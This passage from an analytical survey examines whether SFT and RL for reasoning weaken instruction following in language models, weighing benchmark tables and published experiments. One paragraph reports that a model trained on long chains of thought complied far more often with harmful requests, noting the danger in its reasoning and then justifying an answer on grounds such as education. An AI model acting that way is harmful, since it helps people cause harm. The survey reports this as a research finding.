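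The Qwen team did not publish an IFEval score from before reasoning RL, so the first score in the table, 73.0, could be higher or lower than the score after the initial fine-tuning. The team reports 79.5 for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an earlier chat model of the same size. The 73.0 is below that score, and the finished model's 85.0 is above it. The weak transient view predicts this pattern, but one would also expect it if the model had never lost any instruction-following ability and hadn't yet been taught to follow instructions when it scored 73.0.

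### Why Qwen separated the two modes

In July 2025, the Qwen team gave up on combining the modes and released new versions of Qwen3 that either always think or never do. Willison's blog note *Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking-2507* calls this a reversal of the April approach. Nebius (2025), a cloud company that hosts the models, quotes the team as saying that they would train the two separately to get "the best quality possible". Qwen's documentation says the decision followed community feedback and further research, and lists instruction following among the improvements in the non-thinking version.

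The team did not say which qualities had suffered. Mathematics is a plausible candidate, since Qwen3-32B's mathematics scores fell more during fusion than at any other stage. If so, the team first accepted weaker problem solving to get one versatile model, then decided that the loss wasn't worth it.

This counts somewhat against the strong transient view, which holds that repair involves no trade-off. It doesn't show that reasoning and instruction following conflict, because the team separated thinking and non-thinking modes, and a model that always thinks still has to follow its operator's instructions. Not every developer separated the modes. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an NVIDIA model that has both and uses the same empty thinking block to switch off reasoning.

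### Rufus-Air before and after reasoning RL

The most detailed account so far comes from Amazon. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, September 2026) describes eight stages of post-training on GLM-4.5-Air-Base, a public base model with 106 billion parameters. The team began with SFT, followed by RL for reasoning, then coding, then instruction following. The next three stages trained the model as an agent, which works through tasks by calling tools. The final stage was RL from a reward model of human preferences.

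In the table, IFBench is the harder test of checkable constraints, Multi-challenge tests whether a model keeps following instructions over a conversation, and GPQA consists of graduate-level science questions. A dash means the team published no score for that checkpoint.

| Checkpoint | IFEval | IFBench | Multi-challenge | AIME 2025 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 88.3 | 57.8 | – | 90.8 | 68.2 |
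| After reasoning RL | – | – | – | 88.0 | 73.5 |
| After coding RL | 90.5 | 63.8 | 31.1 | 87.6 | 67.9 |
| After instruction-following RL | 94.5 | 77.8 | 55.8 | 86.4 | 71.1 |
| After general agent training | 96.2 | – | – | – | 76.4 |
| After coding agent training | 95.7 | – | – | – | – |
| Finished model | 95.4 | 76.9 | 65.8 | 88.3 | 75.6 |

The SFT checkpoint already followed instructions well, so its scores had room to fall. Reasoning RL then trained it on about 121,000 mathematics, science and puzzle prompts, and coding RL on about 29,000 programming problems. The rewards depended on correct answers and passed tests. The team set the KL penalty to zero in reasoning RL and for most of coding RL, so almost nothing in the algorithm kept the model close to its earlier behaviour. After both stages, its IFEval score was 2.2 points higher and its IFBench score 6 points higher.

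This is the best evidence from the three pipelines that outcome rewards need not weaken instruction following. The increases could be partly due to chance, especially on IFBench, which has only 300 prompts, but a large hidden loss on these two benchmarks is very unlikely.

Two features of the training recipe may have protected the model's instruction following. The team had already fine-tuned the model on nine million varied examples, and RL is slow to select against following an instruction when a model almost always complies. During reasoning RL, the team also penalized correct answers longer than the shortest correct one in the group, partly because models trained with reasoning RL tend to write more without solving more problems. A developer who skipped these steps might see a different result.

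The evidence on instruction following over several turns is less clear. After coding RL, the model scored 31.1 on Multi-challenge, below the 36.0 of GLM-4.5-Air, the finished model from the base model's developer. Chang and colleagues treat this as a weakness left over from SFT, but they did not run the test on the SFT checkpoint, so the model may never have learned the skill, or reasoning and coding RL may have weakened it.

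### What instruction-following RL added to Rufus-Air

The next stage rewarded a response only if it met every condition in the prompt. Programs checked some conditions, and another model judged the rest. After 90 training steps, the score on IFEval had risen by 4 points, on IFBench by 14 and on Multi-challenge by almost 25. The score on AdvancedIF, which combines complex instructions, long conversations and system prompts, rose from 45.5 to 62.9.

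The team also ran this stage directly on the SFT checkpoint. They report larger gains when it followed reasoning RL, especially on AdvancedIF, and explain that a model has to reason about complex instructions before it can satisfy them all. If that is right, reasoning training prepares a model to follow instructions, which is nearly the opposite of the structural view.

The explanation is plausible, but Chang and colleagues give no scores for the alternative run. The larger gain could also come from a lower starting score. If reasoning RL had weakened the model on AdvancedIF, the next stage would have had more to restore. This doesn't explain the gains on IFEval and IFBench well, since both scores had risen beforehand. To let readers check it on AdvancedIF, where the difference was greatest, the team would need to publish the SFT checkpoint's score and both final scores.

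The team concludes that instruction-following RL does not reduce reasoning ability. AIME fell by 1.2 points, about a third of a problem, and GPQA rose by 3.2. Neither change means much, because two runs of the same AIME test on the SFT checkpoint differed by 4.6 points, and the team reports GPQA scores of both 71.1 and 73.4, in different tables, for the checkpoint after instruction-following RL. With this much noise, a loss as large as the one the Qwen team accepted could go undetected.

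Coding may be an exception. The LiveCodeBench score was 75.9 after coding RL but 71.2 after instruction-following RL, a difference the team does not discuss. The drop may be an artefact, because the coding stage had its own evaluation protocol and the team picked the checkpoint with the highest score, which chance had probably raised a little. If the two scores are comparable, instruction-following RL lowered coding performance by 4.7 points, more than Qwen3-32B lost on its version of the benchmark. Later training brought the score back to about 76.

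Two other finished models start from the same base, which allows a rough comparison of whole pipelines. On AIME 2025, GLM-4.5-Air scored 84.2, Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-3 scored 83.8, and Rufus-Air scored 88.3. On IFBench, they scored 33.6, 29.3 and 76.9 respectively. Models with similar mathematical ability can therefore differ widely in how well they follow unfamiliar constraints, and the difference can't come from the base model, which all three share.

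Some of the gap may reflect training on similar constraints. IFBench has been public since 2025, and the Amazon team found and removed 130 training examples that overlapped with it. But text matching can't catch every example that teaches the same type of constraint in different words.

### Whether agent training undid the gains

The two agent stages that followed come close to testing whether the repair lasts through further training on outcomes. General agent training rewarded the model if its tool calls left a simulated database in the right state, and coding agent training rewarded it if its work passed the tests. Neither reward covered instructions about style, length or wording.

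The IFEval score rose from 94.7 to 96.2 in the first of these stages, then fell to 95.7 in the second. The 94.7 comes from re-evaluating the checkpoint that had earlier scored 94.5. After a search stage and the preference stage, the finished model scored 95.4. Its Multi-challenge score was 10 points higher than after instruction-following RL, although no later stage targeted that benchmark and the team can't say which one helped.

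The IFBench result is harder to interpret. The score fell slightly, from 77.8 to 76.9, but the same finished model scored 80.7 in the evaluations that the team ran during the preference stage. This 3.8-point difference between two scores for one model is larger than the apparent loss of 0.9 points.

Later agent training did not erode the gains on any benchmark the team tracked. This counts against the prediction that compliance will fall again whenever developers return to rewarding results, but the test was mild. The general agent stage lasted only 68 steps, and the team ended the coding agent stage when compute ran out. Selection pressure was also weak, because at 95% compliance it is only about a fifth of its maximum.

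In the preference stage, Chang and colleagues first trained on an unfiltered set of prompts, and instruction following and coding noticeably worsened. With another set, instruction following and scientific reasoning declined. The reward model could not reliably detect whether a response met complex constraints. The team abandoned both runs and found a set of prompts that did less harm, so the finished model's scores don't include these losses. Instruction following can evidently get worse again after it has been repaired, and here the cause was a reward meant to capture what people like rather than a reward for correct answers.

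### Putting instruction following first

Amazon and Qwen rewarded instruction following after reasoning training, while NVIDIA has tried the reverse order. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) puts instruction-following RL before RL on mathematics, code and software engineering, and its successor makes instruction following the first RL stage. Yang and colleagues found that this stage can lower ArenaHard scores, whereas later training on human preferences barely affects instruction following. Starting with instruction following therefore let them repair the damage to general answers afterwards.

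Nemotron-Cascade 2, trained in this order, scored 82.9 on IFBench, compared with 71.5 for Nemotron-3-Nano, another NVIDIA model from the same base. If outcome rewards reliably weakened instruction following, this order should produce a model that follows instructions badly. Yang and colleagues say that RL in one domain rarely lowers scores in domains the model trained on earlier.

The developers' pipeline includes a step specifically for recovering lost scores, called on-policy distillation, and they do not claim that such losses never happen. They use the best checkpoint in each domain as a teacher. The current model writes its own answers, and training moves its word choices towards those the teacher would have made. This lets a developer use an earlier version of a model to restore what a later version has lost, without designing a new reward. But the final IFBench score reflects this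 recovery as well as the stages before it, so it can't show how much compliance the other RL stages preserved on their own.

Nemotron-Cascade 2's results are also uneven. It beat Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a model of similar size, by almost 13 points on IFBench, but scored 45.3 on Multi-challenge, where the Qwen model scored 60.0. Meeting unusual constraints in a single answer (IFBench) and keeping track of instructions over a conversation (Multi-challenge) seem to be partly separate skills, and a developer can restore one without the other.

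### Gaps in the developers' evidence

Developers choose which results to publish, and many of the benchmarks they report also guide their development decisions. The Amazon team, for example, tuned reasoning RL against GPQA and monitored AIME for declines. Teams that monitor a benchmark tend to stop, adjust or discard a run that lowers its score. Published pipelines therefore show that a careful developer can avoid large losses on the benchmarks it monitors, but they are much weaker evidence about how often losses occur or about instructions that nobody was testing.

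Most stages are also single training runs. Training involves chance, so a second run with the same data and settings might end with different scores. Evaluating one checkpoint many times doesn't measure this variation between runs. None of the three teams reports repeating its whole pipeline.

Amazon also changed its set of benchmarks from one stage to the next, so readers often can't follow a score through the whole pipeline. Chang and colleagues acknowledge this and decline to attribute such score changes to any one stage.

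The order of training may explain why reasoning RL looks better in these tables than in the comparisons by Fu and colleagues. They compared finished chat models with versions that other researchers had trained further on reasoning. DeepSeek ran reasoning RL on a model that scored 14 points lower on IFEval than DeepSeek's own chat model, and the Qwen team ran it before most of their instruction-following training. Only the Amazon model already followed instructions as well as a good chat model before reasoning RL. It still did afterward, but we can't tell from one run whether that was due to reinforcement learning, the nine million examples or the penalty on long answers.

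## Training experiments that produce the loss

Developers' stage-by-stage scores leave the cause of the loss uncertain. To isolate it, researchers start several training runs from the same model, use the same problems and vary only the method. Fu and colleagues ran such experiments and concluded that imitation and reinforcement learning both weaken instruction following. Researchers later attributed most of the loss to imitation, and found in one experiment that even this loss can disappear if training continues long enough.

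### MathIF and its survey of reasoning models

MathIF has 420 prompts, each adding constraints to a mathematics problem. There are 140 prompts each with one, two and three constraints. Fu and colleagues took 90 problems from each of four collections and another 60 from AIME. They drew on 15 constraints covering the length, wording and format of a response and how it begins or ends. A program checks whether responses meet the constraints. The researchers left out combinations that conflict, and read through the prompts for constraints that contradict the problem.

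Besides hard accuracy, the benchmark measures soft accuracy, which gives partial credit. For example, a response that meets two of three constraints scores 67%.

Hard accuracy among the 23 models tested in 2025 ranged from 7.62% for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct to 50.71% for Qwen3-14B. Size explained little of the difference. Qwen3-4B scored 44.05%, slightly more than a 70-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1.

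The training method didn't explain the ranking either. Among models with 32 billion parameters, one trained only to imitate R1 scored 42.62%, and QwQ-32B, whose training included reasoning RL, scored 40.24%. s1-32B, also trained by imitation, and Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B, also trained with RL, were near the bottom at 20.95% and 15.47%.

The survey gives little evidence that any of these models lost an ability. It includes a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from R1, which scored 17.14%, and DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview, which other researchers trained from that model with RL and which scored 14.52%. That difference is small enough to be noise. The survey includes no general chat models, so Fu and colleagues used the three before-and-after pairs mentioned earlier to see how reasoning training affects them. Besides the drop from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct to s1-32B, IFEval scores fell from 90.4 to 78.7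 when Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct became a distilled R1 model, and from 80.0 to 57.1 when Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct became OlympicCoder-32B. These losses are far too large to be noise. All three reasoning models learned by imitation alone, although one of the paper's tables doesn't mark OlympicCoder that way.

### The training runs on Qwen2.5

To compare methods directly, Fu and colleagues trained four Qwen2.5 models on a set of about 40,000 mathematics problems. They used QwQ-32B to generate solutions for SFT, then discarded wrong solutions and any with a chain of thought over 8,192 tokens, which left about 18,000. For RL, they used GRPO with a reward for correct answers, either after SFT or directly on the starting model. One variant added a reward of 0.1 for using the tags that separate the reasoning from the answer. The table gives hard accuracy on MathIF.

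| Training | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.00 | 15.95 | 9.28 | 9.76 |
| SFT | 7.86 | 7.86 | 7.86 | 8.09 |
| SFT, then RL | 7.86 | 7.62 | 7.14 | 8.57 |
| RL alone | 9.52 | 10.48 | 8.33 | 7.85 |
| RL alone, with tag reward | 10.95 | 14.52 | 7.62 | 7.86 |

Fifteen of the 16 trained models scored lower than the model they started from, which the paper describes as "a slight but consistent drop". But with 420 prompts and scores this low, the difference between two models has a standard error of about two percentage points. Thirteen of the 16 differences are smaller than 2.2 points, so none of those 13 is strong evidence on its own. Their agreement is also weaker evidence than it looks, because each starting model's score is the baseline for four comparisons, and a baseline that was high by chance would make all four look like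 losses.

The three remaining drops all come from Qwen2.5-7B. SFT cut the number of prompts on which the model met every constraint from 67 to 33, a fall of 8.1 points, or 3.6 standard errors, which is too large to be noise. RL alone produced a fall of 5.5 points, or 2.3 standard errors, which is probably real but less certain given how many comparisons the table contains. The two trained models differ by only 2.6 points, or 1.3 standard errors, which is too small to establish that RL did less damage than SFT.

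With the tag reward, the loss shrank to 1.4 points, well within noise. This may be because a model that doesn't mark off its reasoning mixes it into the response, where it can break a word limit or use a forbidden word. But the model trained with the tag reward also learned less mathematics, so it may have forgotten less because it changed less. Its average score on five mathematics benchmarks rose from 13.6 to 24.8, compared with 28.4 for RL without the tag reward.

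All four models scored near 8% after SFT, whatever their starting score. That looks like a floor, the score a model gets from constraints it meets by accident, such as a ban on a word it wouldn't have used anyway. If so, three of the four starting models had almost no compliance to lose. Adding RL after SFT raised the mathematics average by 8 to 12 points and changed hard accuracy by less than one point in every case, but this is limited evidence that RL preserves compliance, because there was hardly any left to lose after SFT.

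### What the starting models could do

The four starting models had probably never been taught to follow instructions. Fu and colleagues name them without the suffix "Instruct", which they use for chat models elsewhere in the paper. The 7B model's mathematics score also suggests this. It started the MathIF runs at 4.9, while in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li and colleagues, 2025), the base version of Qwen2.5-7B scored 3.3 on AIME 2024 and the chat version scored 12.0.

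The runs measured how much a base model lost of the limited instruction-following ability it had picked up from pretraining. They don't directly measure what an operator would lose if a developer trained a good chat model this way. The three before-and-after pairs are better evidence for that, but none of them involved RL.

### Limits on response length

Fu and colleagues ran a second experiment on the 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from R1. They trained it further with RL that rewarded correct answers, and varied only the maximum response length. The software cut off any response that exceeded the limit and gave it no reward.

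| Maximum length in RL | Hard accuracy | Soft accuracy | Mathematics average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 17.14 | 36.62 | 36.13 |
| 1,000 tokens | 19.05 | 39.88 | 28.73 |
| 2,000 tokens | 16.43 | 36.75 | 36.32 |
| 4,000 tokens | 16.91 | 35.87 | 40.03 |
| 8,000 tokens | 14.29 | 34.13 | 39.82 |

The paper concludes that training which favours longer chains of thought harms instruction following. None of the four runs differs from the starting model in hard accuracy by much more than one standard error, and the gap between the shortest and longest limits is just under two standard errors. But soft accuracy falls at every step, which makes a real trend more likely than it would seem from the hard scores alone.

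If the trend is real, it is evidence against the strong structural view as much as for it. All four runs rewarded correct answers, yet compliance rose slightly under the tightest token limit and fell under the loosest. The run with a 4,000-token limit gained almost four points in mathematics, and the number of prompts on which it met every constraint fell by just one. Another doubling of the limit brought no further gain in mathematics and lowered hard accuracy further. Long responses seem to cause the harm here, and a developer can discourage them while still rewarding correct answers.

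### Mathematics training on Qwen3-14B

Huan and colleagues compared the two methods more cleanly by training three copies of the Qwen3-14B base model on the same 47,000 mathematics problems. They trained two copies to imitate correct solutions by Qwen3-32B, one on solutions that included its chain of thought and the other on solutions from its non-thinking mode. They trained the third with GRPO, rewarding correct answers and using no KL penalty.

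| Training | AIME 2024 | IFEval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.0 | 69.2 |
| SFT on solutions with thinking | 52.0 | 42.3 |
| SFT on solutions without thinking | 16.0 | 41.4 |
| RL | 55.7 | 70.0 |

The RL copy learned slightly more mathematics than the better SFT copy, and its IFEval score did not fall. Its word choices on IFEval prompts also stayed close to the base model's, with a KL divergence of 0.019 compared with 0.283 for the copy trained without thinking. This divergence was measured on the prompts with instructions, so it avoids Luo and colleagues' objection that KL divergence on the new task can hide changes elsewhere.

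In one example, the prompt asked for a resignation email with a title in double angle brackets and told the model to repeat the request first. The copy trained on solutions with thinking deliberated about what counted as the request, then repeated itself for more than 3,000 tokens and never wrote the email. The RL copy repeated the request and wrote a polite letter, but used an ordinary subject line instead of the bracketed title. It had kept the base model's level of compliance, but a model at that level still breaks many instructions.

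The IFEval score of 42.3 for the SFT copy trained with thinking is weak evidence that it forgot how to follow instructions. Huan and colleagues also tested the developer's finished Qwen3-14B, which scored 90.5 without thinking but only 42.9 with it. In the Qwen team's own tests of the larger Qwen3-32B, the two modes scored within two points of each other. Something in Huan and colleagues' setup probably penalised thinking, perhaps by counting the chain of thought as part of the response. They also had the models always choose the most likely next token on IFEval, which can cause loops like the one in the email example.

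The other SFT copy's score of 41.4 is harder to dismiss, because the finished Qwen model scored 90.5 in the same setup when it answered directly. This loss, the more trustworthy of the two, came from training the SFT copy to imitate solutions without long chains of thought, from which it learned little mathematics.

### Public models trained both ways

Huan and colleagues also scored more than 20 public reasoning models. The table shows eight of them next to the models they started from. It also includes General-Reasoner (SFT), which the researchers trained as a counterpart to the public, RL-trained General-Reasoner.

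| Reasoning model | Starting model | Method | IFEval before | IFEval after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenThinker2-7B | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | SFT | 80.0 | 47.7 |
| S1.1-7B | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | SFT | 80.0 | 40.2 |
| S1.1-32B | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | SFT | 79.1 | 52.8 |
| LIMO-32B | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | SFT | 79.1 | 75.9 |
| General-Reasoner (SFT) | Qwen3-14B base | SFT | 69.2 | 31.7 |
| General-Reasoner (RL) | Qwen3-14B base | RL | 69.2 | 72.0 |
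| SimpleRL-7B | Qwen2.5-7B base | RL | 47.4 | 48.4 |
| SimpleRL-14B | Qwen2.5-14B base | RL | 57.2 | 63.1 |
| DAPO-Qwen-32B | Qwen2.5-32B base | RL | 83.8 | 59.8 |

The paper concludes that the choice between SFT and RL is the best predictor of whether a model keeps its general abilities. But every RL model in its survey started from a base model, while most of the SFT models started from chat models, which had far more instruction-following ability to lose. The scoring problem with long chains of thought may also have lowered the SFT models' scores. Only the General-Reasoner pair used both methods from the same starting point, and the difference between those two models is large.

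LIMO-32B lost only about three points after imitating reasoning traces, so imitation doesn't always cause a large loss. DAPO-Qwen-32B is an exception among the RL models. It fell 24 points, which would be the largest loss from RL in any of these experiments if the figure is right. However, its starting score of 83.8 is suspicious, because it would mean that the 32B base model follows instructions better than its own chat version and 27 points better than the 14B base model. A measurement error seems more likely than a real ability that the chat model lacks.

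### Longer imitation can undo the loss

Huan and colleagues stopped SFT after one and a half passes through the data. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, suspected this was too early. They trained the Qwen3-14B base model on long chains of thought that Qwen3-32B had written for 20,480 mathematics problems. After one pass, the model was better at mathematics and worse at following instructions, as before. They then trained for eight passes and tested checkpoints along the way.

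The model's IFEval score started at 64.2, dropped to 36.1 a quarter of the way through the first pass, and rose to 68.9 by the end. On difficult science questions, the average response grew from about 1,000 tokens to 23,000 when performance was worst, then shrank to 9,000. Ren and colleagues suggest that a model first learns to write long responses and only later learns to use the length well. Some of the drop may therefore come from responses that never reach an answer, as in the email example, which can happen even if the model hasn't forgotten the instruction.

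Recovery depended on the model and the data. Qwen3-8B finished about two points above its starting score, but InternLM2.5-20B, from another developer, fell from 51.1 to 46.9. The smallest model, with 1.7 billion parameters, finished slightly below its starting score.

Ren and colleagues also separated the effect of long reasoning from that of imitation by removing the chains of thought from the same examples and leaving only the final worked solutions. The table gives the final IFEval scores. NuminaMath, in the last column, consists of short human-written solutions to the same problems, and some of these solutions are missing steps.

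| Starting model | Before SFT | Long chains of thought | Same solutions, chains removed | NuminaMath |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B base | 64.2 | 68.9 | 71.7 | 52.8 |
| Qwen3-8B base | 54.8 | 56.6 | 63.7 | 37.8 |
| InternLM2.5-20B base | 51.1 | 46.9 | 52.6 | 39.1 |

Including the chains of thought lowered the final score in all three comparisons, by 3 to 7 points, though the smallest difference could be noise. The short, uneven solutions caused much larger lasting losses, of 11 to 17 points. Poor examples seem to hurt instruction following more than long ones do, at least when training is long enough for the early drop to pass.

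Although the same 14B model's IFEval score recovered, the share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from 20.0% to 53.7% after training on long chains of thought, compared with 23.3% after training without them. In its chain of thought, the model often noted the danger and then justified answering anyway, for example on educational grounds.

Ren and colleagues also ran GRPO on the same problems for the same number of updates. Two versions with different format rewards finished at 65.9 and 69.7 on IFEval, about the same as SFT. This comparison is weak evidence about RL's side effects, because the RL models had barely learned the main task. They scored below 20 on AIME 2024, compared with 66.0 for the SFT model and 55.7 for the RL model that Huan and colleagues trained.

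The experiment also started from base models, to separate learning a new ability from keeping an old one, so it doesn't show that a chat model that loses 20 points on IFEval would regain them with more passes through the data. Anyone with the s1 training set could test this with little compute, and the result would strongly affect the case for the view that the loss is transient.

### RL on models that already follow instructions

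*The Reasoning Trap* reports one of the few reasoning RL runs that start from a chat model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The 2.6-point drop on IFEval, mentioned earlier, is within noise. The model's score fell by 1.4 points on ComplexBench, which tests prompts with several constraints at once, and rose by 9.9 points on a test of using tools over several turns. The researchers ran these tests to check whether a general decline in instruction following could explain the model's invented tool calls, and concluded that it couldn't.

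The same chat model scored 62.4 on IFEval in that paper and 80.0 in the tests by Huan and colleagues. Studies set up and score the benchmark differently, so scores are comparable only within the same study.

Chen and colleagues also used chat models, from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families. They trained each model on one task, such as an arithmetic puzzle, and measured how much worse it became at others, including IFEval. With SFT, settings that taught the new task better also caused more forgetting. This trade-off remained even when the model imitated its own correct answers, so the source of the examples can't be the only cause. RL caused less forgetting for the same improvement on the new task. But the arithmetic puzzle is far simpler than the problems used to train reasoning models, and long RL runs might behave differently.

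### Forgetting after large-scale and prolonged training

Public reasoning models give some idea of what happens at larger scale. In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2026) compared nearly 30 models with the versions they were trained from. An average score can stay level while a model forgets some answers and learns others, so they counted the individual questions each model got right before training and wrong afterwards. They then subtracted the number expected from guessing.

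Reasoning training caused low to moderate forgetting in most cases, where moderate means 10% to 20% of questions. Harmon's team grouped SFT and RL because the two had similar effects. That similarity seems to contradict Huan and colleagues, but the studies measured different things. Harmon's team tested mostly knowledge and reasoning, and found little forgetting in the S1.1 models, whose IFEval scores fell by 26 to 40 points in the other study. A model can evidently keep its knowledge and still become much worse at following instructions, although the scoring problem probably exaggerates the contrast.

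Some of the forgetting that Harmon and colleagues recorded was a failure to follow instructions. OpenCodeReasoner, trained on programming problems, gave a number when the question asked for the letter of an option. Other coding models embedded their answers in Python code. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, which had been trained with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, sometimes ignored the prompt and produced random text in several languages. Reinforcement learning may not be the cause, because the developer had first trained the model on a large amount of mathematical text.

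Training on a broad mix of subjects seemed to reduce forgetting. Merging a trained model with its earlier version did not reliably reduce it. One merged model improved slightly, and another got much worse.

Phan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reasoning Gains*, studied prolonged RL with checkable rewards and found that public reasoning models had become worse at perceiving images and staying faithful to their source material. Like Luo and colleagues, they warn against relying on a KL penalty to prevent this. They instead use replay, which mixes examples of older skills into the training. Their method continually shifts weight from objectives that have stopped improving to those that lag behind or fluctuate. In tests on two models that handle images and text, it preserved general abilities and improved reasoning.

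These results make it hard to argue that RL is harmless no matter how long it runs. Most of the training experiments that found no loss on IFEval were short. Huan and colleagues trained for 140 steps, while DeepSeek trained R1-Zero for roughly 10,000. But replay's success suggests that developers can prevent much of the forgetting if they know which skills to include in the replayed data.

### How much of the loss belongs to each method

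SFT, which trains a model to imitate examples, accounts for most of the measured loss. Every large fall in a chat model's IFEval score came from SFT, while the one RL run on a chat model with published scores lowered the score by less than three points. When Huan and colleagues started from base models, short SFT lowered IFEval by 27 to 38 points, and RL on the same problems did not lower it. Flawed scoring may have inflated some of the SFT drop. The long reasoning traces explain only part of the damage. Where Ren and colleagues could isolate their effect, the traces accounted for a loss of 3 to 7 points, less than poor examples did, and training too briefly made a temporary loss look permanent.

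The best evidence that RL alone weakens instruction following is the MathIF run on Qwen2.5-7B, where the score fell from 15.95 to 10.48. The measured drop was about two-thirds as large as the drop from SFT in that experiment, but the uncertainty is wide enough that RL's true effect could be anywhere from very small to as large as SFT's.

That result may be compatible with Qwen3-14B showing no loss, because the two studies used different tests. IFEval uses tasks like writing emails and essays, while MathIF adds constraints to the kind of problem that RL had trained the model to solve. RL could teach a model to ignore everything but the answer on mathematics problems without changing how it writes emails. Testing the Qwen3-14B copies on MathIF would help to settle this. A better experiment would train one copy of a good chat model by SFT and another by RL until both reached the same mathematics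 score, repeat each run several times, and test both versions on IFEval and MathIF.

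## Tests on fixed models: constraints, thinking and length

Training experiments compare models with different weights, so a lower score can mean that a model either lost an ability or stopped using it. Researchers can tell these apart by keeping the weights fixed and changing only the prompt, the thinking mode or the length of the chain of thought. If compliance rises, the model already had the ability. These tests can also show whether following an instruction makes a correct answer less likely, which must be true for an outcome reward to discourage compliance.

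### What constraints do to accuracy

Fu and colleagues gave their 23 models the MathIF problems with and without the added constraints, and 21 solved fewer problems when the constraints were added. The table shows results for eight of the models, in per cent.

| Model | Correct without constraints | Correct with constraints | Change | Met every constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 59.76 | 36.43 | −23.33 | 22.14 |
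| DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview | 58.10 | 36.19 | −21.91 | 14.52 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 52.86 | 31.67 | −21.19 | 17.14 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 71.43 | 57.62 | −13.81 | 42.62 |
| Qwen3-14B | 71.43 | 64.29 | −7.14 | 50.71 |
| Qwen3-32B | 72.62 | 70.00 | −2.62 | 43.81 |
| QwQ-32B | 70.95 | 68.81 | −2.14 | 40.24 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B | 65.48 | 67.62 | +2.14 | 15.47 |

Following the constraints can't explain all of the loss in the weakest models, although the paper takes these losses as a sign that doing so harms mathematical reasoning. The 1.5-billion-parameter distilled model met every constraint in only 17% of its responses, yet its share of correct answers fell by 21 points. Even if following the constraints had turned a right answer into a wrong one in all of those responses, about four points of the loss would have to come from responses that broke a constraint. The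 extra text in the prompt seems to have disrupted the model's work whether or not it obeyed.

Qwen3-32B and the 32-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 started from almost the same accuracy and met the constraints about equally often, but the distilled model lost 13.8 points of accuracy and Qwen3-32B lost 2.6. If constraints like these inherently interfered with solving problems, the two losses should be closer. Training evidently has a large effect on how well a model can solve problems while following constraints.

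Qwen3-32B solved 11 fewer of the 420 problems, which is within the noise. If the drop is real and came entirely from the 44% of responses that complied, complying lowered accuracy by about six points. The earlier GRPO example assumed a gap of 25 points. With a gap of six, a compliance bonus of just over 0.06 would cancel the pressure against complying.

In the four models that Fu and colleagues examined by problem source, the proportional loss of accuracy under constraints was larger on GSM8K, a set of primary-school word problems, than on the harder AIME. The strong structural view would suggest the opposite, because if constraints do harm by taking away room that a model needs for its reasoning, they should matter most on the hardest problems. Models also comply more often on easy problems, which may explain part of the difference. Some of the loss may not reflect worse mathematics, since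 the checker requires an exact match with the known answer and could miss a right answer in an unusual format.

### Do correct answers and compliant answers exclude each other?

Fu and colleagues' second argument is that models often sacrifice correctness for compliance, or the reverse. They infer this from the result mentioned earlier, that in four models fewer responses were both correct and compliant than were only correct or only compliant.

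This doesn't follow, because the overlap between two uncommon outcomes is small even when neither affects the other. The 1.5-billion-parameter distilled model was correct on 31.67% of prompts and compliant on 17.14%. If the two were unrelated, it would do both on 0.3167 × 0.1714 of the prompts, or 5.4%. The same calculation for all four models gives these expected shares:

| Model | Correct | Compliant | Expected both | Expected only correct | Expected only compliant |
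|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 32.1 | 27.9 | 9.0 | 23.2 | 18.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 31.7 | 17.1 | 5.4 | 26.2 | 11.7 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B | 51.9 | 13.6 | 7.0 | 44.9 | 6.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 36.4 | 22.1 | 8.1 | 28.4 | 14.1 |

Three of the four models are correct less than half the time and compliant less than half the time, so "both" would be the smallest of the three groups by chance alone. For Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B, "both" and "only compliant" would be nearly equal by chance, so a smaller "both" group would be at most slight evidence of interference.

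The real overlap would have to be smaller than the expected one to show interference, and the paper doesn't compare the two. Differences in problem difficulty would also complicate the comparison. The 1.5-billion-parameter model met every constraint on 32% of the GSM8K problems but only 12% of the AIME problems, and it presumably solved more of the easier problems too. Both kinds of success would then be concentrated on the easier problems, which would raise the overlap above 5.4% even if meeting constraints had no effect on solving problems. A fair test would compare the real and expected overlap within each set of problems.

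### Asking a chat model to think first

Li, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Fails*, tested the same models with and without a chain of thought. They either had the model answer directly or prompted it to think step by step about the constraints, then answer under a separate label. They used IFEval and ComplexBench, which has 1,150 instructions. Constraints in ComplexBench can depend on one another, and a model that fails one also fails every constraint that depends on it.

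Thinking before answering lowered nearly every model's IFEval score and every model's ComplexBench score. On IFEval, Llama-3-8B-Instruct fell from 75.2 to 59.0 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 86.5 to 79.5, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet lost only 0.4 points. Its built-in thinking mode also scored 0.4 points below its direct answers.

The researchers read the responses that changed and found that thinking often helped with structure, such as valid JSON, and with odd requirements like using the letter q six times. It hurt when the model planned the content but overlooked a simple rule, or added a helpful explanation that broke one.

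At least one of their published examples suggests that the scoring overstates the harm. The prompt asked for an Italian haiku without commas. The model's haiku had none, but the response was scored as a violation because the thinking contained commas. Many operators hide the chain of thought from users, and for them that response would have been fine. If other prompts were scored this way, some of the measured loss comes from violations in the thinking rather than in the answers.

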